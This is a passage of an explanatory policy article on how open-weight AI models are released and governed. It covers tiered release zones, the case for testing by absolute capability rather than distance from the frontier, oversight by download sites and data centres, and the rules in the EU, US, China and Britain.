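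Tse and colleagues describe several intermediate steps between a closed service and a free download, such as access for approved researchers or downloads for approved users. Their framework, published in November 2026, sorts models into three zones. Green-zone models can be released in full, yellow-zone models need a restricted or staged release, and red-zone models stay unpublished while their developers re-evaluate them. They also consider how well society could absorb the harm, so a model might be too dangerous to publish in April but acceptable in October, once enough people had installed their updates. They leave this assessment to overall judgement, but a developer could tie the release date to measurements of how many systems have been updated.

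A model with restricted downloads can still leak. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model only to researchers who asked for it, and a copy was on the open internet within a week, as Bernardi and colleagues note. A leak permanently ends the delay that restricting access gave defenders.

Developers could also publish a weaker model than the one they keep. Besides filtering dangerous material out of the training data, researchers have tried to confine selected abilities to separate modules, which the developer removes before release. Amodei considers this promising, but Tse and colleagues note that it has worked only on a small scale so far.

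### Lighter checks for models behind the frontier

Tse and colleagues expect developers to test a model more the closer it is to the closed frontier. A model that surpasses the frontier gets the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continued monitoring. A model level with the frontier gets standard tests. They consider simplified tests and industry self-governance sufficient for a model well below the frontier.

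Allowing simplified tests for models "well below" the frontier saves small developers a lot of money, but it is the wrong way to decide which models need full tests for threshold harm, because the threshold stays fixed as the frontier advances. Suppose that "well below" means more than six months behind. Six months after the frontier reaches a dangerous capability, a model that barely has it starts to qualify for simplified tests, although it can do the same damage as the first model that had it. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having High biological capability in July 2025. Under this rule, an open-weight model with the same biological capability would have needed only simplified tests from early 2026.

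In 2025, offenders adopted open video models to make abuse imagery, although these models were less capable than the closed ones. A developer that compared its model only with the frontier could therefore have concluded that it had little to check, and missed this risk.

The framework partly addresses this with *red lines*, fixed limits for cyber, biological and other dangers at which a developer should suspend a release. But a developer that runs only simplified tests may never find out that its model has crossed one. Choosing tests by a model's absolute ability would be safer. For example, any model that matched ChatGPT Agent in biology would get the full set of tests, however many months behind the frontier it was. A model that fell below every such threshold could still get the simplified tests.

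Z.ai, one of the framework's two authors, was publishing models behind the closed frontier when it helped write this advice. But it had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, so even an imperfect one is an improvement.

### Download sites and data centres

Tse and colleagues see the sites that distribute models as one of the few places left to check users' identities and monitor use once weights are public. Hugging Face could remove modified versions that no longer refuse anything. That would inconvenience casual users, who might not know where else to look, but it would hardly affect a determined group, which can remove the refusals from the official version itself or get a copy from another site. People who upload altered versions also tend to drop the original developer's restrictions on use.

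Companies that rent out data-centre chips have more control over who runs the largest models, because few people own a machine that can run GLM-5.3. They could check the identity of anyone who rents eight H200s and investigate signs of abuse. Epoch AI encountered no such supervision in its Firefox experiment. Tighter checks would still miss attackers who own the hardware, break into someone else's or rent from a company abroad. They would also miss nearly everyone who runs a small model at home, including many of the people who make abuse images.

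### What governments require

The clearest binding duties are in the European Union, whose AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since August 2026. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. For the most capable models, including open ones, the code covers safety evaluations, adversarial testing, protection against theft and the reporting of serious incidents. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that the code concentrates on safeguards and documentation before release because developers can hardly monitor open-weight models afterwards. Someone who changes a model substantially can take on a developer's legal duties, but a criminal who removes its refusals is unlikely to comply with them.

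The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. The White House framework for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk reportedly covered only certain closed models in the summer of 2026. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but Chinese regulation targets political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse, Stanford researcher Graham Webster said, according to The Next Web. A Chinese standards committee has also called on developers and open-source communities to agree on prohibited uses, though publishing a list does not enforce it. Britain tests models at AISI, but Özcan and colleagues found no British rules specific to open-weight models in July 2025.

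Because of these differences, a model can be released without meeting the strictest rules. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after hardly any testing. A user in Paris can then download the model from a developer in another country, and the European Commission can fine the developer but cannot get the file back.

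No government or company can recall the copies of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 that people already have. Data centres can refuse to run them and police can arrest people who misuse them, but otherwise potential victims must rely on their own defences. Toner warns that a new technique could also suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave defenders with no buffer.
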